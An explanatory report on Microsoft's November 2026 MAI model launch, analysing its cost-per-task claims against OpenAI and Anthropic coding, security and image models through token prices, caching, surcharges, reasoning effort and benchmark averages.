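# Microsoft's cost-per-task pricing of its November 2026 MAI models against OpenAI and Anthropic

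## What did Microsoft announce, and what is cost per task?

Microsoft announced seven new MAI models on 17 November 2026 at its annual Ignite conference in San Francisco. MAI is the brand under which Microsoft sells models developed by its own AI division, Microsoft AI, which Mustafa Suleyman runs. The models compete with OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, which is roughly three quarters of a word, and buyers tend to compare models by their price per million tokens. Microsoft instead advertised its new coding and cybersecurity models on cost per task, the average cost of having a model attempt a whole task.

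Microsoft AI said in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) that it focused on price because customers' spending on tokens is climbing fast and they want models cheap enough to run day and night.

Microsoft both partners and competes with the companies it is undercutting. It holds a major stake in OpenAI (AI Founders, *Microsoft's In-House AI Models Cut Costs Up to 89% Versus OpenAI*, 2026) and offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside its own in its Copilot assistant and Azure cloud. Suleyman (2026) presented Microsoft's first family of seven MAI models on 2 June 2026 in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. That month, he said Microsoft wanted to reduce what it pays Anthropic and eventually pay nothing, according to 楊 (2026) in *AI成本大降溫！微軟擴大採用自家模型，科技巨頭策略轉向*.

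### The seven models

Press accounts of the November line-up disagree with one another. The most likely list is this:

- MAI Code 2 writes and debugs software, including changes that span many files.
- MAI Code 2 Flash handles high-volume coding chores such as explaining code, small edits and routine fixes.
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash does defensive security work across whole codebases.
- MAI Image 2.7 generates images from text.
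- MAI Realtime 1 holds spoken conversations, with speech going in and speech coming out.
- Decision 1.1 makes automated decisions inside large software systems.
- MAI Transcribe 2 turns audio into written transcripts.

Microsoft AI's announcement leads with the security model, the two coding models and the image model. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) also lists Realtime 1 and Decision 1.1.

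The last model on the list is less certain. *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) includes transcription among the new models, while gen-ai.news, in the later *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026), includes "language routing". Transcription fits better. *Microsoft AI launches seven new models across tasks* (eCommerceNews, 2026) reported that the June family included version 1.5 of the transcription model, and Microsoft AI's website now offers version 2. The site's menu has no routing model. The confusion may have come from Model Router, a feature of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models.

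Microsoft built Decision 1.1 on Gemma 4, a Google model, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026). That makes it a slightly awkward fit in a family of in-house models. In June, Microsoft AI had emphasized that it trained its models from scratch.

### Where the 95 percent comes from

Microsoft AI gave price comparisons for three of the seven models. The table lists them in the company's words, with the saving each one implies.

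| MAI model | Rival | Microsoft AI's wording | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | "beats GPT-6 Astra's quality at less than 2% of the cost per task" | over 98% |
| Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | "98% of the coding quality" at "about 40% of the price" | about 60% |
| Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | "96% performance for just 5% of the price" | 95% |
| Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | "65% of the price" | 35% |
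| Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | "20% of the price" | 80% |

The reported saving of "up to 95 percent" compares MAI Code 2 with Opus 5.5 alone, and comes from subtracting the 5% in the Opus 5.5 row from 100%. Against GPT-6.1 Sol, the saving is about 60%, so a company that now uses OpenAI's model for coding should expect far less than 95%. Microsoft's cybersecurity comparison implies an even larger saving, of more than 98%.

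The word "price" in the coding comparisons is misleading. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, the cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026) explained that the 5% figure compares average bills on a set of benchmark tasks, not token prices. The average was about 31 cents for MAI Code 2 and $6.31 for Anthropic's model. Aleinikov also pointed out that the 31 cents depends on a temporary half-price promotion.

"96% performance" is a ratio between two pass rates, which are the shares of benchmark tasks that models complete correctly. Neither MAI Code 2 nor Opus 5.5 completes 96% of the tasks. The ratio for Code 2 Flash is unclear because Microsoft AI wrote that the model "matches of the performance" of GPT-6 Luna, apparently leaving out a word or figure after "matches".

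Microsoft concedes that its models are slightly worse at coding and asks buyers to accept this in exchange for a much smaller bill. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for "Good Enough" Coding Models*, read the launch as a bet that software teams need affordable, specialized models more than they need the best model for every job. Whether the trade makes sense for a given team depends on what determines its bill.

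### What a buyer pays for

Vendors charge by the token for both a language model's input and its output. Input is everything the customer sends, including the question, any instructions and any files, and output is everything the model generates in return. Vendors generally charge several times more per token for output, because a model can process its input all at once but has to generate output one token at a time.

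Vendors usually have a third price, for cached input. When a request begins with text that the model has just processed for the same customer, the vendor can reuse the stored results instead of repeating the computation, and it charges a fraction of the normal input price for that text.

For a single question and answer, cached input hardly matters. It matters a great deal for an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, files and instructions; GitHub Copilot CLI, which runs in a programmer's command line, is one. The work goes roughly like this:

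1. The harness sends the model the bug report, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model generates a short request, for instance to search the code for the word "checkout".
3. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the transcript.
4. The harness sends the model the entire transcript, old and new, and the model generates its next request.

The harness and model repeat steps 2 to 4 to open files, edit them and run tests, until the model generates a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend everything each time.

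The repetition adds up quickly. Say the first request holds 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000 more. After 20 steps the last request is 48,000 tokens long, about the length of a short novel. But the model has processed the early parts of it over and over. In general, with a first request of P tokens, growth of d tokens per step and n steps, total input comes to

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

which here is 580,000 tokens. Only 48,000 of them were new when the harness sent them. The other 532,000 were repeats, and a vendor with a working cache would bill them at the cached rate. The formula also contains the square of n, so an agent that needs twice as many steps uses more than twice as much input.

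The bill depends on the harness as well as the model. One harness might paste a whole file into the transcript where another pastes ten lines, and a model trained with a particular harness may need fewer steps in it. In *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), Microsoft AI described working on the fit between model and harness by giving an earlier coding model further training inside the GitHub Copilot harness, under a heading where it promised "less tokens".

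Cost per task also depends on a setting called reasoning effort. Many current models generate working text, often called thinking, before they answer. The user may never see this text, but vendors generally bill it at the higher rate for output tokens. Reasoning effort controls how many tokens a model may use for thinking. Raising it often improves results on hard problems and usually increases the bill.

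### Cost per task

Cost per task puts all of this into one figure. For a single attempt at a task, multiply the number of tokens of each type by the price of that type and add up the results:

cost of one attempt = (new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Dividing by a million is necessary because vendors quote prices per million tokens. Cost per task is the total cost of all the attempts in a benchmark divided by the number of attempts.

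Two models can therefore differ in cost per task because of the price of their tokens, the number of tokens they use, or both. A price list shows only the prices, and even these are not directly comparable, because each company splits text into tokens differently. The same file may come to noticeably more tokens for one model than for another.

An invented example shows how misleading a price list can be. Model A charges $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $8 for output. Model B charges twice as much for each. Both work on the checkout bug, starting with 10,000 tokens and adding 2,000 per step, made up of 500 tokens of model output and 1,500 of tool results. Model B fixes the bug in 20 steps, while Model A makes some mistakes and needs 40.

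| | Model A (cheap tokens, 40 steps) | Model B (expensive tokens, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 88,000 tokens, $0.18 | 48,000 tokens, $0.19 |
| Cached input | 1,872,000 tokens, $0.37 | 532,000 tokens, $0.21 |
| Output | 20,000 tokens, $0.16 | 10,000 tokens, $0.16 |
| Cost of the attempt | $0.71 | $0.56 |

Model A's tokens are half the price, but it takes twice as many steps, and the job costs about a quarter more. If cost rose in proportion to the number of steps, the job would cost the same with either model. Almost all of the difference comes from cached input, because Model A repeatedly processes its growing transcript.

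However, the ranking can reverse without either company changing a price. Suppose the customer raises Model B's reasoning effort so that it generates 1,500 tokens per step instead of 500, and the harness leaves the extra thinking out of the transcript, so nothing else changes. Model B's output now costs $0.48, its total bill rises to $0.88, and Model A becomes cheaper. A cost per task is only meaningful together with the tasks, harness and effort setting used to measure it.

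The effect of a price change, however, is easy to calculate. If a vendor halves all three token prices and the model behaves as before, cost per task also halves, then returns to its earlier level when the discount ends.

Agents sometimes get stuck and repeat a failed approach for dozens of steps, which can raise the average cost per task. These runs are disproportionately expensive because input grows with the square of the step count. If Model A continued for 100 steps, the attempt would cost $2.95, more than four times as much as its 40-step run. If one run in ten were that long, its average cost per task would rise from $0.71 to $0.93. The average includes the full cost of a long run whether or not it produces a working checkout page. An agent that gives up after three steps lowers the average even though it hasn't fixed the bug.

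## What do the MAI models and their rivals cost at published prices?

Microsoft did not publish token prices for its coding models at launch. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an entry in a British software directory, lists the price as "not stated per token". Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*, the models' product page, gives only relative costs, such as 5% of the cost of Opus 5.5.

The rivals' prices are easy to find because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, publishes what it charges for each company's models in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft's general Copilot assistant. The best figures for MAI Code 2 are second-hand. 송 (2026), in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2, 비용 40%에 GPT-6.1 Sol 성능 98%…할인가 기준*, gave prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, rising to $1 and $5 when a discount ends on 17 May 2027. 송 took the numbers from the website Fello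 AI, which attributed them to GitHub's price page. Aleinikov gave the same prices and date.

The table shows dollars per million tokens. The rivals' rows are GitHub's standard prices, before any surcharge.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Date of the price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.50 | not reported | $2.50 | 18 November 2026 | 송 |
| MAI Code 2, list price | $1.00 | not reported | $5.00 | after 17 May 2027 | 송 |
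| MAI Code 2 Flash, promotional price | about $0.05 | not reported | about $0.25 | 18 November 2026 | estimate from 송 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, list price | about $0.10 | not reported | about $0.50 | after the promotion | estimate from 송 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 24 November 2026 | GitHub |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 24 November 2026 | GitHub |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 24 November 2026 | GitHub |
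| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 24 November 2026 | GitHub |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 24 November 2026 | GitHub |

### How firm are the MAI prices?

The MAI rows lack official confirmation. GitHub's list of 24 November includes only one Microsoft model, the older MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. It also omits GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which GitHub added to Copilot on 17 November, the same day as the MAI models. GitHub had probably not yet updated the list for the 17 November launches, so the missing MAI models are only weak evidence against the reported prices. Aleinikov named public pricing tables among the review's sources and may have checked the figures independently of Fello AI.

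Microsoft disclosed the discount itself. According to TrustList, the company calculated MAI Code 2's costs in its announcement at a 50% promotional price. Only the dollar amounts and the end date depend on outside reports, so they are less certain. If the date is right, the promotion lasts exactly six months from the launch. Such offers are common in Copilot. For example, GitHub sold Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output until 1 December 2026, when the price was due to double.

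The price of MAI Code 2 Flash is less certain. 송 relayed Fello AI's statement that its tokens cost about a tenth as much as MAI Code 2's, which gives roughly $0.05 for input and $0.25 for output during the promotion, then $0.10 and $0.50 afterwards. The estimate is plausible because the later prices match the list price of MAI Cyber 2 Flash. The new model would also be much cheaper than the one it replaces, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, for which GitHub charges $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. GitHub will retire that model on 18 December, according to Fello AI.

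TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) confirms from Microsoft's announcement that the half-price promotion also covers Flash. Spcnet.it's *MAI Code 2* (2026), an Italian blog post, gives Microsoft's cost figures for both models and states that the promotional prices behind them run until 17 May 2027. However, its only worked example is MAI Code 2, so a buyer planning to use Flash beyond May should check the end date with GitHub.

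If the estimate for Flash is right, its list price equals the standard prices of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and its tokens are cheaper than theirs only during the promotion. Any further saving would have to come from using fewer tokens or avoiding surcharges.

### What token prices can and cannot explain

Every model in the table costs five times as much for output as for input, so the mix of new input and output does not affect their relative prices. At the promotional price, MAI Code 2 costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and an eighth as much as Opus 5.5 for both input and output.

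Cached input could change those ratios. It costs one twentieth of the regular input price for OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but one tenth for Microsoft's older coding model. If MAI Code 2 follows the older model, its cached input costs $0.05 during the promotion. That is half of Sol's cached price, whereas its regular input price is a quarter of Sol's. An agent that works for many steps mostly processes cached input, so on a long job MAI Code 2's bill could approach half of Sol's even if both models used the same number of tokens.

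Prices alone could explain Microsoft's claim that MAI Code 2 costs about 40% as much as Sol, but not its claim that the model costs 5% as much as Opus 5.5. Even with a quite generous guess about its cached price, MAI Code 2 would cost at least 10% as much as Opus 5.5 for the same number of tokens. Opus 5.5 must therefore have used many more tokens than MAI Code 2 in Microsoft's tests.

On GitHub's list, Opus 5.5 costs exactly twice as much as its rival Sol for input, cached input and output. But Microsoft's own percentages imply that an Opus bill would be about eight times the size of a Sol bill.

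### Surcharges for caching and long inputs

For all five rivals, GitHub charges more for tokens it stores for later reuse, a charge it calls cache write. Four of the five also cost more when the input passes a certain length.

| Model | Cache write | Long-input threshold | Input above it | Cached input above it | Output above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.50 | 272,000 tokens | $4.00 | $0.20 | $15.00 |
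| GPT-6 Luna | $0.125 | 272,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | 272,000 tokens | $20.00 | $2.00 | $75.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | none | | | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.125 | 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |

The cache-write price is always 1.25 times the input price. Anthropic has long charged it instead of the ordinary input price, so storing text adds a 25% surcharge. Customers recover that surcharge the first time the model reuses the text. Sending 10,000 tokens to Sol twice costs 4 cents without a cache, but 2.6 cents if the first request stores them and the second reuses them. Customers lose money only on stored text that the model never reuses.

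The surcharge for long inputs can add far more to the cost. Above their thresholds, OpenAI's three models cost twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for everything above its threshold, which is much lower. Vendors with such tiers have generally charged the higher price for the whole request, including cached text, not just for the tokens beyond the threshold.

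The agent from the previous section starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, 500 of them output, so its input passes 100,000 tokens at step 47. With Haiku 5.5, the cost of a step then jumps from about 0.15 cents to 0.75 cents. It keeps rising as the transcript grows, reaching about 1.1 cents at step 80, for a total of about 36 cents over the 80 steps. GPT-6 Luna, with the same standard prices, would do the same 80 steps for about 11 cents, because the input never reaches Luna's threshold of 272,000 tokens.

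Microsoft put the cost of MAI Code 2 Flash at 65% of Luna's but 20% of Haiku 5.5's, which implies that Haiku cost about three times as much as Luna despite their identical standard prices. The surcharge on long inputs could produce a gap of that size, but so could Haiku taking more steps or generating more thinking.

Neither 송 nor Aleinikov mentioned surcharges for MAI Code 2. GitHub lists no cache-write charge and no long-input tier for the older MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. If the new models also have neither, their price advantage would grow slightly in ordinary use and considerably against Haiku 5.5 on long jobs.

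### How Copilot turns tokens into a bill

Copilot customers pay in AI credits. GitHub calculates the dollar cost of the tokens a customer uses and converts it at one cent per credit, so an allowance lasts proportionally longer on a cheaper model.

The 20-step checkout page repair from the previous section uses 48,000 tokens of new input, 532,000 of cached input and 10,000 of output. Including the cache-write charge, it would cost about 27 credits with GPT-6.1 Sol and 55 with Opus 5.5. The same number of tokens would cost roughly six to eight credits with MAI Code 2 at its promotional price, depending on its price for cached input, which is unreported. In practice, the models would use different numbers of tokens, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

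Every Copilot plan includes an allowance of credits. Each individual plan has its own allowance, while companies on the Business and Enterprise plans get an allowance per user and share the total, so heavy users can use credits their colleagues don't. Beyond the allowance, GitHub charges for extra credits at the same token prices. Customers can avoid extra charges by setting a budget of zero dollars and telling GitHub to stop usage at that limit.

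GitHub (2026) made the two new models available on different plans:

| Copilot plan | MAI Code 2 | MAI Code 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free | no | yes |
| Student | no | yes |
| Pro, Pro+ and Max | yes | yes |
| Business and Enterprise | yes | yes |

Users can select the models in Copilot's command-line tool, website and mobile app, and in the main programming editors, including Visual Studio Code and JetBrains. On company plans, GitHub switches new models on automatically unless an administrator has turned off that default or blocked the model. Spcnet.it advised administrators to check the setting before staff ask where the new model is.

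Copilot does not bill all usage by the token. Some people on older annual Pro and Pro+ plans still pay per request, with a multiplier for each model, and Spcnet.it found no multiplier for MAI Code 2 in GitHub's launch notice. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, use no credits, and paid plans include them without limit.

Automated code review is a bigger exception. GitHub chooses the model for each review and does not disclose which one. It estimates an average of $0.25 for a light review, $1.50 for a balanced one and $10 for the most thorough, plus charges for the computers that run the review. If a team reviews every change this way, much of its bill might not change even if it switches all its other work to MAI Code 2.

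For now, buyers have few other places to get the coding models. Microsoft offers Flash in Foundry as a limited-access preview, according to TrustList. The company has promised to bring both models to OpenRouter, Vercel and several other outside services, but has not given dates. Those services may set different prices.

### The security model

Microsoft compared MAI Cyber 2 Flash with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the price table. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), citing the footnotes to Microsoft's comparison, gives the Microsoft model's list prices as $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. The footnotes list Astra at $10, $1 and $50 on Azure, the same as GitHub's prices.

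Each price is exactly one hundredth of Astra's. If both models used the same number of tokens, Microsoft's would cost 1% as much per task. Microsoft's claim of "less than 2%" would hold even if its model used nearly twice as many tokens. This comparison uses list prices, whereas the coding comparisons depend on a discount.

The claim to better quality is less impressive. Microsoft reported that its model succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark that tests whether a model can discover real software vulnerabilities, while the rival succeeded on 91.5%. Microsoft left out 92 of the benchmark's 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On the remaining 813, its lead comes to six or seven tasks, which could be due to chance. The rival also ran with half the reasoning budget, which probably lowered both its score and its cost. The two models seem to have performed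 about equally well under those settings, at very different costs.

Customers cannot buy the model at $0.10 per million tokens. Microsoft is putting it only into its own security products, starting with Codename MDASH in mid-December. TrustList notes that the cost figures describe Microsoft's evaluation, not what a customer pays. Customers benefit from the saving only if Microsoft passes it on in the price of its security products.

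### Image and speech models

Microsoft charges per image for its image models. 杨 (2026), in *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场，用 1/5 价格击败 GPT Image 2.6 登顶*, reported official prices of about $35 per 1,000 images for MAI Image 2.7 and about $10 per 1,000 for a faster version, MAI Image 2.7 Flash, or about 3.5 cents and 1 cent per image. Both are in public preview in Foundry.

Microsoft AI, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, says the larger model costs 20% as much as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6. It also cites the firm's image-editing leaderboard, where MAI Image 2.7 ranked first at launch. 杨 gave its score as 1,215, four points ahead of GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, the version OpenAI recommends for detailed work.

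The scores use the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, which converts the gap between two competitors into a chance of winning. Microsoft's four-point lead is so small that people comparing edits from the two models would prefer Microsoft's only about 50.6% of the time. Microsoft AI also reports a 65-point gain over its previous version, MAI Image 2.6, which is equivalent to winning about 59% of comparisons.

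OpenAI charges for images by the token, which makes the price claim harder to check. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million tokens for text input, $8 for image input and $30 for image output. If $35 is a fifth of the rival's price, 1,000 Sunburst images cost about $175, or 17.5 cents each. At OpenAI's rate, 17.5 cents would pay for roughly 5,800 output tokens, ignoring input.

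OpenAI lets customers trade speed for more detail in an image, and the leaderboard entry that Microsoft cites is marked "max". A customer who needs less detail would probably use fewer tokens and pay OpenAI less, so the saving could be smaller than 80%. 杨 noted Microsoft's caution that the comparison depends on the configuration, the task and the evaluation method.

Token prices would be a poor substitute for a price per image, because companies divide images into tokens in different ways. In July, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* listed an earlier high-end model at $106 per million image output tokens, more than three times OpenAI's $30, but that does not necessarily make its images more expensive.

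There is no confirmed price for Realtime 1, MAI Transcribe 2 or Decision 1.1 to compare with rivals' prices. Decision 1.1 is on general sale in Foundry, according to Aleinikov, so customers there can see its price. Vendors often charge for transcription by the hour of audio and for synthetic speech by the character of text, so Microsoft's advertised discounts for coding can't be used to estimate what a call center would save by switching to its speech models.

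## How did Microsoft compute cost per task?

Microsoft ran each model on a set of coding benchmarks, multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the token prices, and averaged the costs. The benchmarks for MAI Code 2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode 1.1. Microsoft left out FrontierCode for the smaller models (MAI Code 2 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5), as 吴丽 (2026) reported in *微软编程 AI 模型*.

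The models ran in GitHub Copilot CLI at their maximum reasoning effort, according to Aleinikov, who labels all the results "MSBench". That seems to be the name of Microsoft's own platform for running benchmarks, not an additional test. TrustList adds that Microsoft ran the tests without subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent can start to handle part of a job in a separate transcript. Each task therefore used one agent and one growing transcript, like the checkout page repair in the first section.

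Microsoft priced its own models' tokens at the half-price promotional rate. It presumably used standard prices for the rivals.

### What the benchmarks ask of a model

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks in a command-line terminal, such as building a program or repairing a server's configuration, and checks the results with automated tests. GitHub uses the benchmark to evaluate Copilot's harness and describes it as a measure of the command-line workflows that developers use.

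SWE-Atlas (SWE stands for software engineering) tests how well a model understands a large codebase. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes the question-and-answer part of SWE-Atlas, which has 124 technical questions. To answer them, a model has to read a lot of code but change little or none of it.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the task descriptions are about a third as long as those in the older benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the rest of what the maintainer wants. Cognition grades the quality of the code as well as whether it works. Microsoft promises that MAI Code 2 delivers changes that maintainers would merge, which is roughly what FrontierCode measures.

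DeepSWE asks for larger code changes than FrontierCode does, according to Cognition, which nevertheless considers its own benchmark harder for agents.

These differences affect cost as well as difficulty. Input accounts for most of the cost of answering questions about a codebase, while a large code change takes more output, which costs five times as much per token. A company whose programmers mostly ask questions about old code could see quite different savings from one whose agents write new features.

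### The average bills

Spcnet.it gives Microsoft's dollar figures for all six models. The last column compares the Microsoft model with each of its rivals.

| Model | Average cost per task | MAI model's cost as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.309 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | 4.9% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | $0.052 | |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.080 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.319 | 16% |

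Five of the six figures fit Microsoft's advertised percentages, but the one for Haiku 5.5 does not. Microsoft put the cost of Flash at 20% of Haiku's, which would make Haiku's average about 26 cents, not 32. Microsoft may have rounded 16% up to 20%, but it gave the Luna comparison as 65%, so its rounding would be inconsistent. The 32-cent figure makes Flash look cheaper relative to Haiku than Microsoft advertised.

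The two MAI models are harder to compare with each other because only Code 2's average includes FrontierCode. Code 2 appears to cost about six times as much per task as Flash, but the gap on the same tasks is smaller if FrontierCode tasks are unusually expensive.

### Separating token prices from token use

A model can be cheap because its tokens are cheap or because it uses few of them. Microsoft reported only the combined effect, but anyone with the token prices can separate the two:

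cost ratio = token-price ratio × token-use ratio

Each model has separate prices for new input, cached input and output, so the calculation needs a common unit. For all six models, output costs five times as much as new input, so one output token can count as five new input tokens, and a cached token as a small fraction of one. Dividing a model's average bill by its price for new input gives its price-weighted tokens, the amount of new input that would have cost the same.

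For MAI Code 2, dividing $0.309 per task by $0.50 per million tokens gives about 618,000 price-weighted tokens per task. The same calculation gives about 381,000 for Sol and 1,577,000 for Opus 5.5. The table compares each rival with MAI Code 2.

| Rival | Cost per task | Token price | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.46 times | 4 times | 0.62 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.4 times | 8 times | 2.55 times |

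Opus 5.5's tokens cost eight times as much as MAI Code 2's, and Opus used about two and a half times as many, so MAI Code 2 cost about 5% as much per task. If both models had used the same number of tokens, it would have cost 12.5% as much.

MAI Code 2's tokens cost a quarter as much as Sol's, but it used about 1.6 times as many, so its cost per task was 41% of Sol's. GitHub introduced MAI Code 2 as a model that gives "focused responses" with less unnecessary back and forth. That may well be true compared with its predecessors, but in these tests it produced longer output than Sol or took more steps.

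A buyer who took Microsoft's word "price" literally would look for 40% on a price list, where the real figure is 25%.

The comparison between the two rivals is more reliable because it doesn't depend on Microsoft's token prices, which haven't been officially confirmed. An average task cost 8.3 times as much with Opus 5.5 as with Sol. Opus's token price was twice Sol's, so Opus must have used about 4.1 times as many price-weighted tokens. If some of Sol's requests were long enough to incur its surcharge, the gap in token use was wider.

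The *Models Engineering Index*, a personal project that compares models on engineering tasks, offers some outside support for a gap of this kind. It lists Opus 5.5 as using about six times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Sol and costing about nine times as much. The tasks are different and GPT-6.2 Sol is newer than the model Microsoft tested, so the numbers should not match exactly. But they make it unlikely that Microsoft's result for Opus is just a quirk of its tests.

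If MAI Code 2's cached input costs $0.05 per million tokens, the checkout agent from the previous sections would reach Sol's average bill in about 48 steps, MAI Code 2's in about 56, and Opus 5.5's in about 131.

Opus could also have reached $6.31 in 56 steps by generating about 4,500 tokens per step instead of 500, mostly thinking tokens that the harness leaves out of the transcript. Nobody can tell which happened from an average bill alone. The difference matters to buyers because they can reduce thinking by changing a setting but have much less control over how many steps a model takes.

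### How much does caching change the answer?

The calculation above assumes that MAI Code 2's cached input is discounted as heavily as the rivals', and that the rivals' extra charge for storing text can be ignored. Either assumption could be wrong. The price of cached input also matters because input tokens dominate the bill for coding agents, according to the cloud company DoiT's summary of a preprint by Bai and colleagues on eight leading models.

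Suppose MAI Code 2 has no storage charge and its cached input costs a tenth of its normal input price, as it does for Microsoft's older coding model. With the same token use, a 20-step job for the checkout agent would then cost 7.2 times as much with Opus 5.5 as with MAI Code 2, and 3.6 times as much with Sol. For a 100-step job, where cached input makes up far more of the total, the figures fall to 5.5 and 2.7.

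The smaller the difference in price, the larger the difference in token use must have been to produce Microsoft's averages. The estimates vary with the length of the job and the cached price, but in all of them Opus 5.5 used more tokens than MAI Code 2 (about 2.3 to 3.7 times as many) and Sol used fewer (about 0.6 to 0.9 times as many). Sol would have used more only if the job had more than about 90 cached input tokens for each new one, and even the 100-step job has only about 51.

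Sol's count could also be lower partly because it splits the same code into fewer tokens, but the reason for the lower count doesn't affect the bill.

### Equal token prices, unequal bills

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same standard prices, but in Microsoft's tests the average task cost about four times as much with Haiku as with Luna. If Microsoft's advertised percentages are right and the dollar figure is wrong, it cost a little over three times as much.

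If all of Haiku's requests stayed below 100,000 input tokens, the whole gap came from token use, and Haiku used about four times as many tokens as Luna. Above that length, Haiku's tokens cost five times as much. If that surcharge applied to all of Haiku's requests and none of Luna's, Haiku used only 0.8 times as many tokens as Luna.

The truth is probably in between. On the *Models Engineering Index*, Haiku uses about 2.6 times as many tokens as Luna but costs about 6.4 times as much, so its average cost per token is about 2.5 times as high. If Haiku also used 2.6 times as many tokens in Microsoft's tests, applying the surcharge to only about 13% of them, weighted by price, would have produced the fourfold gap.

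Part of Haiku's disadvantage is therefore avoidable. A harness can summarize a long transcript and continue from the summary. This would keep more requests below the threshold, but the summary might omit a detail needed later.

If the estimate of MAI Code 2 Flash's promotional price is right, its 35% saving over Luna comes entirely from the promotion. Its tokens would cost half as much as Luna's, so it must have used about 1.3 times as many for its cost per task to be 65% of Luna's.

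### Was maximum effort a fair setting?

Microsoft's decision to run every model at maximum reasoning effort is easy to defend. Vendors' effort settings have similar names but aren't equivalent, so one company's "medium" may involve far more reasoning than another's. Using the maximum for every model meant Microsoft couldn't choose a flattering setting for its own model and a wasteful one for a rival. It also shows buyers the best performance each model can offer.

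However, maximum effort is often poor value. More thinking tends to bring diminishing improvements, and many everyday tasks, such as renaming a function or fixing a typo in a test, need hardly any. A model with a very high thinking limit can look expensive on average cost because its last few correct answers took so much thinking, even though few customers would run it at that limit.

In the version of the checkout job where Opus 5.5 generates 4,500 tokens in each of 56 steps, a lower setting that reduced this to 1,500 tokens per step would cut its cost from about $6.31 to $2.98. If MAI Code 2 still cost 31 cents, it would then cost about 10% as much as Opus, twice the advertised figure. But MAI Code 2's cost would also fall at a lower setting, so the ratio could rise or fall.

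Microsoft has trained at least one earlier model to limit its reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* describes adaptive solution length control, which keeps answers to simple requests short and allows more reasoning for difficult ones. Microsoft said the model solved harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens. If MAI Code 2 was trained the same way, running it at maximum effort may raise its cost less than it would raise a rival's. But MAI Code 2 still used more tokens than Sol, so any such advantage did not make it the most economical of the three.

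Microsoft's averages give only one data point per model. A more useful comparison would test every model at several effort levels and show the cheapest setting at which each reaches a given pass rate.

### Testing in Microsoft's own harness

Microsoft has used its own harness as a selling point before. When it compared MAI-Code-1-Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, Microsoft AI emphasized that both ran in the production harness that developers use for everyday work. This makes the comparison more relevant to Copilot customers. A specially built laboratory harness might improve every model's results, but customers would never see those results or pay the costs measured there. Using one harness also gives all the models the same tools and instructions.

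The same tools may not suit every model equally well. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card*, the company trained that earlier model "directly with the GitHub Copilot harness". That kind of training gives a model long exposure to Copilot's tools, including the exact format its requests must follow. A model trained mainly with other tools may make more failed requests or open files it doesn't need, and every extra step adds to the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own coding harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, and a team that uses those could measure a lower cost per task for the two companies' models than Microsoft did.

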